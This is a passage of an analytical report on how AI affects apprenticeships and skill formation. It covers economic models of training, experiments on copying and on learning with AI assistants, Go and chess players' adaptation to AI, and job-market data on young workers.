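The models so far describe a whole economy. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask whether a single apprenticeship is still profitable. Their answer depends on a ratio, which they originally defined as the value of an AI-assisted graduate's work divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), the apprenticeship is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

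A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose that a fully trained graduate produces 100 a year, that the interest rate r is 10 per cent, and that apprentices work unpaid. An apprentice can leave at any time and live on what they already know. To persuade them to stay another year, the firm must teach them enough in that year to raise their earning power by about 10 per cent. Counting back from graduation, an apprentice with T years to go must therefore already be able to produce 100e^(−rT). The value of the whole apprenticeship to the firm, discounted to its first day, is:

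T × 100e^(−rT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of free work, but the apprentice has to start out less productive. The value is greatest when the apprenticeship's length, T, is 1/r, or ten years. The apprentice then starts out producing 100/e, or about 37, and a graduate produces e times as much.

Now suppose AI does all work below a certain level for free. If that level is under 37, the firm's plan doesn't change, because its apprentices already start above it. If the level is higher, apprentices have to start at the AI's level, the firm has less to teach, and training lasts only ln(ratio)/r years.

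| AI's output alone | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 years | 368 |
| 50 | 2 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 95 | 1.05 | 6 months | 49 |

If recruiting and teaching an apprentice uses up 200 units, the firm will still train people when AI produces 50 units, but not when it produces 80. Garicano and Rayo warn that below the threshold, further advances in AI could make whole careers collapse.

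When the ratio is below e, apprenticeships can still be profitable, but profit is no longer guaranteed. For example, if AI raised a graduate's output from 100 to 150 and could produce 75 on its own, the ratio would be 2, but the apprenticeship would be worth 520 to the firm, up from 368 before AI. Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Shorter training can also benefit apprentices, because they spend fewer years on low pay, as long as firms keep hiring them.

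The simplified version assumes that a firm can bring a beginner up to the AI's level at once. If people can learn only so fast, a novice may spend years producing nothing that AI does not supply for free. The threshold therefore looks too optimistic for skills that are slow to learn. The ratio is also difficult to measure. Garicano and Rayo have since changed the denominator to the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The old and new denominators are equal in the simplified version, but a firm could get different numbers for them if such a novice, working with AI, produces much more than AI alone.

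### If the inherited expertise is out of date

None of these models includes u, the chance that the world changes and makes an expert's knowledge wrong. Ide briefly considers whether AI will make some tacit knowledge obsolete, but expects much of it to stay valuable because people will still have to judge when AI's output is reliable.

Rajagopal's check of the proof about sums of whole numbers supports this view, since his own experience of building such sets allowed him to judge it. But the argument shows only that some human judgement will remain necessary, and this may not be the judgement senior people have now. For example, a surgeon who had learned to wait for cataracts to ripen would overrule an AI that correctly advised operating. Checking work may also need fewer people than doing it, especially in mathematics, where proof assistants can verify each step. In the 2025 version, Ide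 also cited the false statements AI systems make as a reason, but that reason weakens as the systems become more accurate.

The 2025 growth formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose that only a share v of what novices learn from experts still works, so that L becomes vL, while the novices' own inventiveness stays the same. Automating 30 per cent of entry-level tasks then lowers annual growth by 0.35 percentage points if all the inherited skill still works, 0.21 points if half of it does, and 0.05 points if a tenth does. If none of it works, losing the apprenticeship does not lower growth.

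When the expertise is still correct, losing it does real harm, and firms may be slow to notice. Suppose that AI produces 95 a year and an expert who catches its rare errors raises that to 100. By the simplified calculation, the firm can profit from only about six months of training, far too little to produce such an expert. But if each year's undetected errors would also do 50 of harm to clients or the public, AI alone is worth only 45, and the ratio of value with the expert to value without is about 2.2. A firm that had to pay for that harm would find about eight years of training worthwhile. So the market may stop training people whose main value is in oversight, even while society still needs them.

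Most of the proposed remedies change who pays. Garicano points to Singapore, whose SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 per cent of wages when firms provide certified training in judgement, and suggests that competing firms could share the expense of developing talent. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that apprentices could agree to work for lower pay for some time after they finish, or that governments could offer grants and loans. A subsidy for each trainee would fund outdated lessons as well as sound ones, so whoever certifies the training must be able to tell them apart. Rayo would prefer universities to teach general principles that apply to many kinds of work, so that graduates start above the AI's level. Such principles may also outlast particular methods, as they did in Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's simulations. But universities may find it harder to teach the tacit knowledge that novices used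 to pick up beside an expert.

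## Controlled experiments on copying and on learning with AI

Experiments can test some of the models' assumptions about how people learn. Researchers can change the right answer partway through a task and record whom participants copy. They can also have people learn something new with AI, then take the AI away and test what they know.

### Whether people keep following veterans

Some evidence supports the prediction that people copy more in a stable world. In *Decreased environmental variability induces a bias for social information use in humans*, Toelch, van Delft and colleagues (2009) reported that people rely more on social information when their environment varies less. In a follow-up, Toelch et al. (2010) found that people copy options whose popularity is rising quickly. Copying these options is a sensible way to catch up after a change, provided a few others have already found the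 new answer.

In *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020) tested whether people also stop following experienced members of their group. In Leipzig, 200 participants played a 100-round farming game in groups of four. Each round, they planted one of four crops. One crop yielded 3 points more on average than the others. Participants could look up their own last harvest, what the others had planted, and how many rounds each person had spent in the region, but not what the others had earned.

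Every 25 rounds, the best crop could change for everyone, like an upheaval that affects a whole profession. Every five rounds, one member of each group also swapped places with someone in another region, where a different crop was best. This swap is like joining a new firm whose staff know their business.

In the five rounds after a swap, 53 per cent of group members chose the best crop. After a general change, only 31 per cent did, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Participants sensibly copied others less after a general change than after a swap. However, they preferred to copy more experienced members in both cases, even though experience no longer indicated who knew the best crop after a general change. Deffner and McElreath's model had predicted a preference for copying the young when change is frequent.

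This mistake probably did little harm. Deffner and colleagues estimate that other people's choices carried 29 per cent of the weight in an average participant's decisions. About a fifth of that, or 6 per cent of the total, came from the preference for veterans. Copying as a whole was worthwhile, since participants who relied more on others tended to earn more, and 37 people who played alone learned more slowly.

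The veterans in this game could also relearn as easily as anyone else. A senior professional who has to give up income to retrain may take much longer, and would then be a worse person to copy. Deffner and colleagues suggest testing this by making players choose between learning and earning.

### How old answers delay recovery

For *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) recruited 4,800 people online to make the decisions in 180 simulated populations, each with 40 generations of 40 members. The task was to judge whether a screen of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow. Some people saw the dots for one second, long enough for people in pilot tests to answer correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. Others saw only how earlier participants had answered. The majority colour switched every ten generations, making the inherited answer wrong.

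The table shows how often copiers were right. In two versions of the task, copiers could give up 0.15 points, out of the 1 point for a correct answer, to see the dots. The figures for those versions cover only copiers who chose not to look.

| What copiers saw | First generation after a switch | One generation later | Nine generations after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person from the previous generation | 29% | 51% | 70% |
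| All 40 people from the previous generation | 11% | 18% | 90% |
| All 120 people from the last three generations | 11% | 15% | 89% |
| All 40, with the option of seeing the dots | 19% | 44% | 93% |
| All 120, with the option of seeing the dots | 21% | 34% | 93% |

People who saw a whole generation's answers usually followed the majority, which made them more accurate in calm periods and almost always wrong after a switch. People who saw only one answer made more mistakes in calm periods, but those wrong answers became correct when the colour switched. As in Sano and Takezawa's simulations, that advantage depends on having only two possible answers.

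Copiers recovered more slowly when they saw more past generations. Two generations after a switch, about 68 per cent of those who saw only the latest generation were right, compared with about 31 per cent of those who saw three. The longer record helped some people spot a new trend and join it early, but many others gave the oldest answers nearly as much weight as the newest. Morgan and colleagues point out that old people who pass on what they remember may make change more dangerous unless they keep their knowledge up to date.

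Checking mattered most in the first generation after a switch, but a typical copier then paid to see the dots only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, because earlier participants still seemed to agree. When copiers could see the previous generation's 40 answers, checking rose to 15 per cent one generation later, once those answers had begun to conflict. About 40 per cent of participants never checked. These results fit the prediction that people stop checking in calm periods, and suggest that disagreement makes them start again. If colleagues all consult the same AI system, they may disagree less when its answer goes out of date, and so have less reason to check.

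Morgan and colleagues did not vary the rate of change, so their results show how people respond to a switch but not how they would behave if switches came more often. Participants also received no feedback and could not see who had succeeded.

### Learning whom to trust

When people get feedback, they change whom they follow quite quickly. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six online experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, participants chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. They also saw what a crowd had chosen. For some participants the crowd had mostly chosen the better colour, and for others the worse one.

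Participants then faced two new colours. On the first choice, 92 per cent of those who had seen a reliable crowd followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen a misleading one. The effect carried over to a different task, in which participants estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their estimate after seeing someone else's. Those who had seen a reliable crowd revised more.

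The crowds were computer-controlled, although participants believed they were seeing earlier players. None of the experiments varied the age of the people being copied or compared different rates of change. Schultner and colleagues studied those questions only in simulations. As the environment became more variable, the simulated individuals learned to give less weight to others' age and past success and more weight to their current earnings. So there is good evidence that people can learn to stop trusting a source that keeps misleading them, but the evidence that they would do the same with elders when change speeds up comes only from simulations. A trainee who learns years later that a mentor's advice was wrong also gets much weaker feedback than participants in the experiments did.

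The last experiment found a drawback to having reliable guidance. Schultner and colleagues assume that people add up the weights of all the cues in front of them to predict a reward, Q. When the actual reward R arrives, the weight of each cue changes by:

α(R − Q)

Here α is the speed of learning, and each cue is either present or absent. Suppose the reward is always 1. If a colour is the only cue, its weight rises to 1. If a crowd always points to the same colour, the two weights rise together and stop at 0.5 each, because their sum already predicts the reward. If the crowd is then removed, the learner expects only half the true reward from that colour.

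The 309 participants in this experiment behaved much as the formula predicts. They chose the better colour about equally often with and without a crowd. Later, choosing without a crowd between two colours that had paid equally well, they preferred the one they had learned about alone. With the crowd's guidance, they had performed about as well but learned less about the colours. AI help could have a similar effect on trainees.

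### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

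The group with AI averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without it, scoring about 50 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and employs Tamkin, gives the other group's average as 67 per cent in its summary of the study, but a gap of 4.15 points would put it at about 65. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All the AI users completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

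The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, and the typical AI user ran into one. The group without AI also had more errors that came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them taught people what the quiz asked about. If this pattern holds in real jobs, using AI takes away some of the practice people need to catch its mistakes.

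More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Even people with long experience may therefore learn less when they use AI to learn something new, though the groups at each level were too small to compare closely.

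Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
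| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69 per cent, slightly better than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 per cent. People chose their own way of using the assistant, so this gap does not show that trainees need only ask better questions. Stronger or more curious programmers may have asked about concepts because they could already write the code. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have been struggling from the start.

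The trial has other limits. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what people would have remembered a month later or learned from using Trio at work. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, though they expect AI agents, which do more of the work unprompted, to reduce learning further. They also did not compare AI with help from a person, and a junior developer might learn just as little if a senior colleague wrote all the code.

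In two early pilots, about a third and then a quarter of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. A firm that relies on trainees to practise unaided may have the same problem.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain was still there a week later. Essay quality changed little.

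In an earlier version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes attributed part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Suppose a student has an hour and normally writes for 40 minutes and reads for 20. If AI cuts the writing to 20 minutes and the student reads for the other 40, they do twice as much reading but get half as much writing practice. A test of facts would then make AI look helpful, even if the student was becoming a weaker writer.

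Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini for about half their lessons over eight weeks. The teacher introduced each topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini was set to guide students instead of answering for them. About 76 per cent of its messages contained questions that led students towards an answer, and only 2 per cent gave a solution directly.

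Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, though the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because students in those countries often progress slowly.

Stronger students benefited most. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. An AI tutor may therefore widen the gap between trainees who already have a good grounding and those who don't.

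Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics experiments, lists 1,637 students at the final test but only 1,423 who took both tests. The trial also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of working in pairs, using tablets or computers, and following a new lesson plan. Google and Fab AI credit the whole arrangement, including the teachers who designed the lessons. In this case, AI supplemented the older generation's teaching rather than replacing it.

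### Help that teaches and help that replaces practice

These results seem to differ because AI took over the activity that was later tested in some trials but not in others. Shen and Tamkin tested people on finding errors, after AI had kept many of them from running into errors they would have learned from. Contractor and Reyes tested students' knowledge of a topic, which AI had given them more time to learn. In Sierra Leone, students still had to work out most of the answers. The trials also differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only which part of the work AI does.

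How easily people can get help matters too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people worked on logic puzzles in three stages and could request simulated AI help only in the second. When help was easier to get, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the final stage. Because people chose whether to ask, some of that difference may be due to weaker solvers asking more often. But if easier access leads people to reason less for themselves, a firm could teach trainees more by making them attempt a problem before consulting AI, though this would slow down their work.

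None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether AI changes how people become experts. The longest, with schoolchildren learning basic mathematics, ran for eight weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure whether people gain skills, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover far more people, but mostly show them using skills they already have.

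*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an observational study that covers a longer period. It used practice records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who had been on teams for the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, a larger shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without AI.

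One explanation is that programmers who use AI to practise more are more likely to qualify for these contests than those who use it to avoid practising. The two groups can submit equally good work with AI, so a firm would have to watch its juniors work without it to find out which of them are learning.

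## What happened to inherited knowledge in Go and chess

Tournament rules forbid professional Go players from using AI during a game, so they regularly show in public what they can do without it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround the most territory. Over centuries, players worked out standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, called joseki, and teachers passed these on to their pupils. A good joseki leaves both players with an equal chance of winning.

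In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind's head recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that many experts had thought this was still a decade away. From 2017, anyone could obtain a program stronger than the best professionals. These programs estimate a player's chance of winning after any move in any position, including positions from games played decades earlier. Researchers could therefore measure how good the inherited moves had been and how players responded once they knew.

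### What players lost by trying something new

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. Each score depended on how much lower the player's chance of winning was after the human move than after the best move chosen by the program KataGo. If KataGo's move gave a 52 per cent chance and the human move 49 per cent, the human move scored 97 out of 100. Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

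Shin and colleagues also identified the move in each game that first made the sequence differ from every earlier game on record. The table compares these moves with all other moves. The figures are percentage points of winning chance, relative to the pre-AI average for other moves.

| Period | Other moves | New moves | Disadvantage of new moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | 0 | −0.608 | 0.608 |
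| Afterwards | +0.598 | +0.505 | 0.093 |

Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that new moves became better than known ones on average. These estimates instead show that new moves nearly caught up but remained slightly worse.

The gap is a rough measure of the value of tradition. In Rogers's model, it is the advantage of copying over trying something untested, and about 85 per cent of it disappeared. AI probably reduced it by exposing weak traditional moves and by letting players test new ideas at home before risking them in a tournament. The measure is rough because "other moves" include everything played after a game departs from previously recorded games, and because a move recently learned from AI stops counting as new once one professional has played it.

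The rules stayed the same, so the weak old openings had always been weak and had not, strictly speaking, gone out of date. Such openings had worked because opponents had learned from the same tradition and couldn't punish them. Once opponents had studied with AI, they could, so for a player choosing what to learn, the effect was much the same as if the rules had changed.

Several of Shin and colleagues' tests suggest that at least some of what players learned from AI was judgement they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than memorised moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining 60 per cent improved too. This test alone is weak, since a player could have memorised a program's second choice. The improvement in moves 21 to 50 is better evidence, because by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier game on record. Players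 also responded better when an opponent departed from the AI's preferred line.

### The fate of the corner patterns

Joseki, the standard corner sequences that teachers had put the most effort into passing on, changed abruptly. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked the first eight alternating moves in each corner across nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The five most popular patterns from before AI quickly fell out of favour, while one that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7 per cent of the total. The new patterns were also better balanced than the ones they replaced, as joseki are meant to be.

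The variety of corner patterns fell at the same time. The four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for about 15 years, but their share then rose to 37 per cent. The chance that two randomly chosen corners showed the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 before AI to about 1 in 20 afterwards. Players spent less time thinking about these patterns during games and more on later positions they couldn't prepare for.

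The strongest players changed their play the most, and their mastery of the old patterns evidently did not stop them from dropping those patterns. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that players need skill to learn from a program that does not explain its moves, because they must work out for themselves why a move is good and how to follow it up.

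### Why younger players improved more

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), the same team scored 749,190 opening moves by 1,241 professionals, taking the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before the first publicly available program to surpass human players came out in February 2017, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the AI's best move. Afterwards that loss was 0.76 points smaller, a drop of about 30 per cent. Moves that lowered the chance of winning by 10 points or more became a third less common. The improvement was largest in the first 30 moves and shrank as the researchers included later stages of the game.

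Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Among players of similar rank, older players' opening moves were better by about 0.05 points before 2017, but younger players' were better by about 0.2 points afterwards. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. This fits the prediction that older people know more only when knowledge changes slowly enough for experience to correct errors.

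Older players may have gained less because they had more habits to unlearn, because they learned more slowly, or because they used AI less. Choi and colleagues had no record of how much each player used AI, so they could not fully separate these explanations.

Some of the evidence suggests that younger players used AI more than older players did. After 2017, younger players' moves became more likely than older players' to match the AI's suggestions, and the difference was greatest for its first choice. Players in China and South Korea improved significantly more than those in Japan, where there had been no AlphaGo match and interest in the program was much lower. This comparison shows that exposure to AI mattered, but not that older players had less of it.

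Outdated habits could explain why the age gap was concentrated in openings, where players had inherited the most knowledge. Younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but 0.050 over the first 180, which implies an average of roughly 0.02 points a move after the thirtieth. However, openings are also the easiest part of the game to study with AI, because the same positions recur.

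Slower learning, rather than habit, could still explain why older players fell behind. The two age groups' openings had followed similar trends before 2017, so older players were not already in decline. But little was changing then, so even slow learners could have kept up. A better test would compare older and younger players who had studied with AI for the same number of hours. If habit were to blame, the older players would fall behind mainly in positions where tradition and AI disagreed.

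Professionals do not seem to improve by practicing with just any computer program. Crazy Stone, released in 2015, was much weaker than they were and did not improve their moves.

### Why chess may have gone the other way

*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and found two large improvements over four decades. The first came with personal computers and internet access in the late 1990s, and the second with neural-network programs in the late 2010s. Younger top players responded more to the first, while adults benefited considerably from the second. In Go, however, younger players gained most from neural-network programs at about the same time.

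Timing could reconcile the two findings. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By the late 2010s, many adult chess players, even those in their mid-thirties, had therefore worked with strong programs for most of their careers. Neural networks gave them a better version of a familiar tool. Older Go players had never had a program worth learning from, and the first one contradicted openings they had played for decades. If this explanation is right, Go players who were young in 2017 should keep up with the next big improvement, even though they will be older by then.

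The first wave of chess technology, personal computers and the internet, made existing knowledge easier to obtain. This probably helped young players most, because established players already had coaches and colleagues. An earlier study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, which Choi and colleagues discuss, supports this. Western European players had access to chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players from 1989, and the computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines, mainly by replacing scarce human training partners. The second wave, neural networks, offered new judgements about positions, which experienced players may have been better able to interpret, just as the strongest Go professionals made the most use of the new corner patterns.

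The elite chess sample also leaves out the lower-ranked professionals whom the Go study included, and "adult" does not necessarily mean 27 or over. Young chess players in the late 2010s had grown up with strong programs, so they may have had less left to gain. Timing seems the most likely explanation because it accounts for both waves in chess and the result in Go, but nobody has tested it directly.

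### How professionals train now

Before AI, Go professionals learned from books and old games, and reviewed finished games together to find mistakes. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, said in a 2021 interview that this joint review had become "almost meaningless", because a program shows at once how much each move lowered the chance of winning.

Michelle Kim (2026), in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a report for MIT Technology Review, describes how studying AI's moves has replaced inherited knowledge in Go. Every morning Shin Jin-seo opens the AI program KataGo, follows the blue spot that marks its suggested move, and tries to work out the reason for the move. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours doing this. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, his moves matched AI's 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5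 per cent for all players.

Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players, learned Go from her father, also a professional. She told the magazine that she needed time to abandon everything she had learned, because the intuition she had built over years "turned out to be wrong". KataGo shows her the chance of winning after each move without an explanation, and she describes learning from it as developing a gut feeling. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind AI's moves. If so, much of what players have gained is tacit, which would explain how they can play better in unfamiliar positions without being able to say why. They may also find this knowledge hard to teach.

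The decline of the old study circles was a smaller loss for players who had little access to them. For decades, serious training meant studying under leading male players, and Nam says that women found it difficult to join the male circles where the most competitive games took place. Women can now study with AI. In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, though a few such successes can't show how much AI contributed. Kim Chae-young says that analysing men's games with AI showed her that men make mistakes too.

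Human teachers still matter for beginners, and perhaps for future champions. Shin Jin-seo, who is known for playing much like AI, trained as a child at his father's academy in Busan. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* recounts that his father gave him problems far too hard for a child, in which he had to work out whether a group of stones could escape capture. Shin began using AI only in 2017, so his career does not show whether someone who learned with AI from the start could become as strong.

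Weaker players may get little from AI alone. Hu Yuqing, a leading Chinese amateur, told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that AI is indispensable for amateurs ranked 6-dan or higher but of limited use to those at 4-dan or below, who memorise its moves without knowing the reasons for them. The late Nie Weiping, one of China's best-known players, added AI to the training at his academy but warned pupils that relying on it too much would make their openings alike. Lee Sedol, by contrast, expects AI teaching to make the game easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, though he said so while demonstrating an AI start-up's Go model.

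Go professionals have argued since at least 2020 about how AI affects their income from teaching. Lee Hajin, a Korean professional, said AI had affected demand for professional teaching, among other things, and antti (2020) disputed many of her points in *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*. The evidence on teachers and study groups is still mostly personal accounts like these rather than counts of pupils or earnings.

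Accounts also differ on whether AI has narrowed the gap in skill between players. Lee Sedol said in July 2026 that AI had widened it because top players use AI better, according to the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* (2026). But Choi and colleagues found that the bottom fifth of professionals reduced their losses in the opening by up to 49 per cent, compared with up to 45 per cent for the top tenth. Both could be right, because everyone can memorise good openings, while the middle of the game depends more on a player's own judgement.

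Even the best Go player remains well behind AI. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with a handicap that let him start with two stones on the board. He lost the first game and won the second, which lasted nearly five hours. Cheon (2026), in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, reports that this was the first time a professional had beaten KataGo in an official game. Shin also won the third game, according to Kwon (2026) in the same newspaper. Few other professionals could hope to do the same. Lantz, in *go lives*, considers Shin more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess.

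### Where other work differs from a board game

The rules of Go are fixed, so a sound opening learned from AI stays sound. In the models' terms, u is close to zero for the game itself, and the upheaval after 2016 came from a single burst of discovery. Unlike a Go player, a doctor or tax adviser who learns from AI also has to notice when its advice has gone out of date.

Fixed rules also allowed AI to learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AI has less chance to practise like this in most professional work.

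Players also get an immediate score for every move from a program far stronger than they are. These scores make bad habits easy to find, and without them Kim Chae-young might never have known that her intuition was wrong. In fields where feedback is slow or unclear, experienced people could keep an outdated habit for years, or abandon a sound one because AI recommended something else. Even in Go, the scores come from programs similar to those the players study with, so players who imitate AI will tend to score well. The younger players' better results against older opponents are a useful check because they do not depend on a program's evaluation.

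Perhaps the most important difference is that Go players still have to play the game themselves. AI would beat any of them, but tournaments ban it and fans prefer to watch people, so professionals have a strong reason to improve their own play by learning from AI. An accountant whose clients want only a correct tax return can let AI prepare it without learning anything from it.

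## Workplace data on how fast skills date and who gets trained

Most researchers judge the value of inherited skill indirectly, from what employers ask for, whom they hire and what they pay, because in most jobs nobody scores each decision as KataGo scores a move in Go. A few have instead measured how people perform at work or watched them learn there, which gives better evidence of whether skill is surviving.

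### What job advertisements show about skill change

The best baseline from before generative AI comes from *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), in which Deming and Noray examined nearly all online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019. They scored each occupation by calculating how much the share of advertisements asking for each skill had changed, then adding up the sizes of these changes, whether up or down. For example, if the share of web design advertisements asking for Flash animation fell from 40 per cent in 2007 to zero in 2019, while the share asking for Python rose from 10 to 60 per cent, those two skills would add 0.4 and 0.5 to the occupation's score.

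A high score does not prove that old skills are no longer useful. An occupation can score highly because employers added requirements without dropping any, and employers may stop mentioning a skill because they take it for granted.

In Deming and Noray's model of a career, workers learn new skills on the job while some of their skills become obsolete. In a simplified version, a graduate starts with skills worth 100, adds 5 a year, and loses a fixed share of the total each year.

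| Share of skill lost each year | Value after 10 years | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 127 | 150 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 8% | 79 | 70 |

The veteran is worth one and a half times as much as the newcomer at 2 per cent, but less than the newcomer at 8 per cent, despite having learned something every year. Consistent with this, Deming and Noray found that earnings rise less with experience in faster-changing careers. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business start with an earnings advantage that shrinks quickly, and they move to slower-changing occupations as they gain experience. An earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, reported that the advantage for applied science and technology degrees falls by more than half in the first decade of working life.

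An advantage that halves in ten years shrinks by about 7 per cent a year. This decline suggests that recent graduates bring skills their seniors lack. Similarly, in Deffner and McElreath's model, copying younger adults worked better when the world changed often. The 7 per cent figure is weaker evidence of u, the rate of change in the models, because the advantage also shrinks when other graduates catch up by learning at work or when technical graduates move to jobs that use less of their training.

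This is mainly evidence of outdated expertise, though outdated and replaced expertise cannot be told apart from job advertisements alone. Employers stop asking for a skill when it no longer works, but also when software can do the work instead.

Measures for the AI period are weaker. The consultancy PwC reported in 2025 that the skills employers wanted were changing 66 per cent faster in the jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that the most exposed jobs are adding tasks that need empathy, judgement or creativity 2.5 times as fast as the least exposed. It also reports that the number of exposed entry-level jobs whose content has become more senior has grown 35 per cent since 2019, while the number of other entry-level jobs has fallen. PwC sells advice on such changes, and a count of new tasks does not show how many old skills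 have stopped being useful. If the pattern is real, employers increasingly want beginners to arrive with the judgement that beginners used to acquire on the job.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest American study of who still gets hired, uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

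Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in those two groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same two groups grew by about 10 per cent, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6 per cent.

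This happened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not appear in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young employment also grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which schools and manuals can teach. These patterns are what one would expect if AI were replacing what beginners know, although the link with codified knowledge loses statistical significance after controlling for each occupation's share of graduates.

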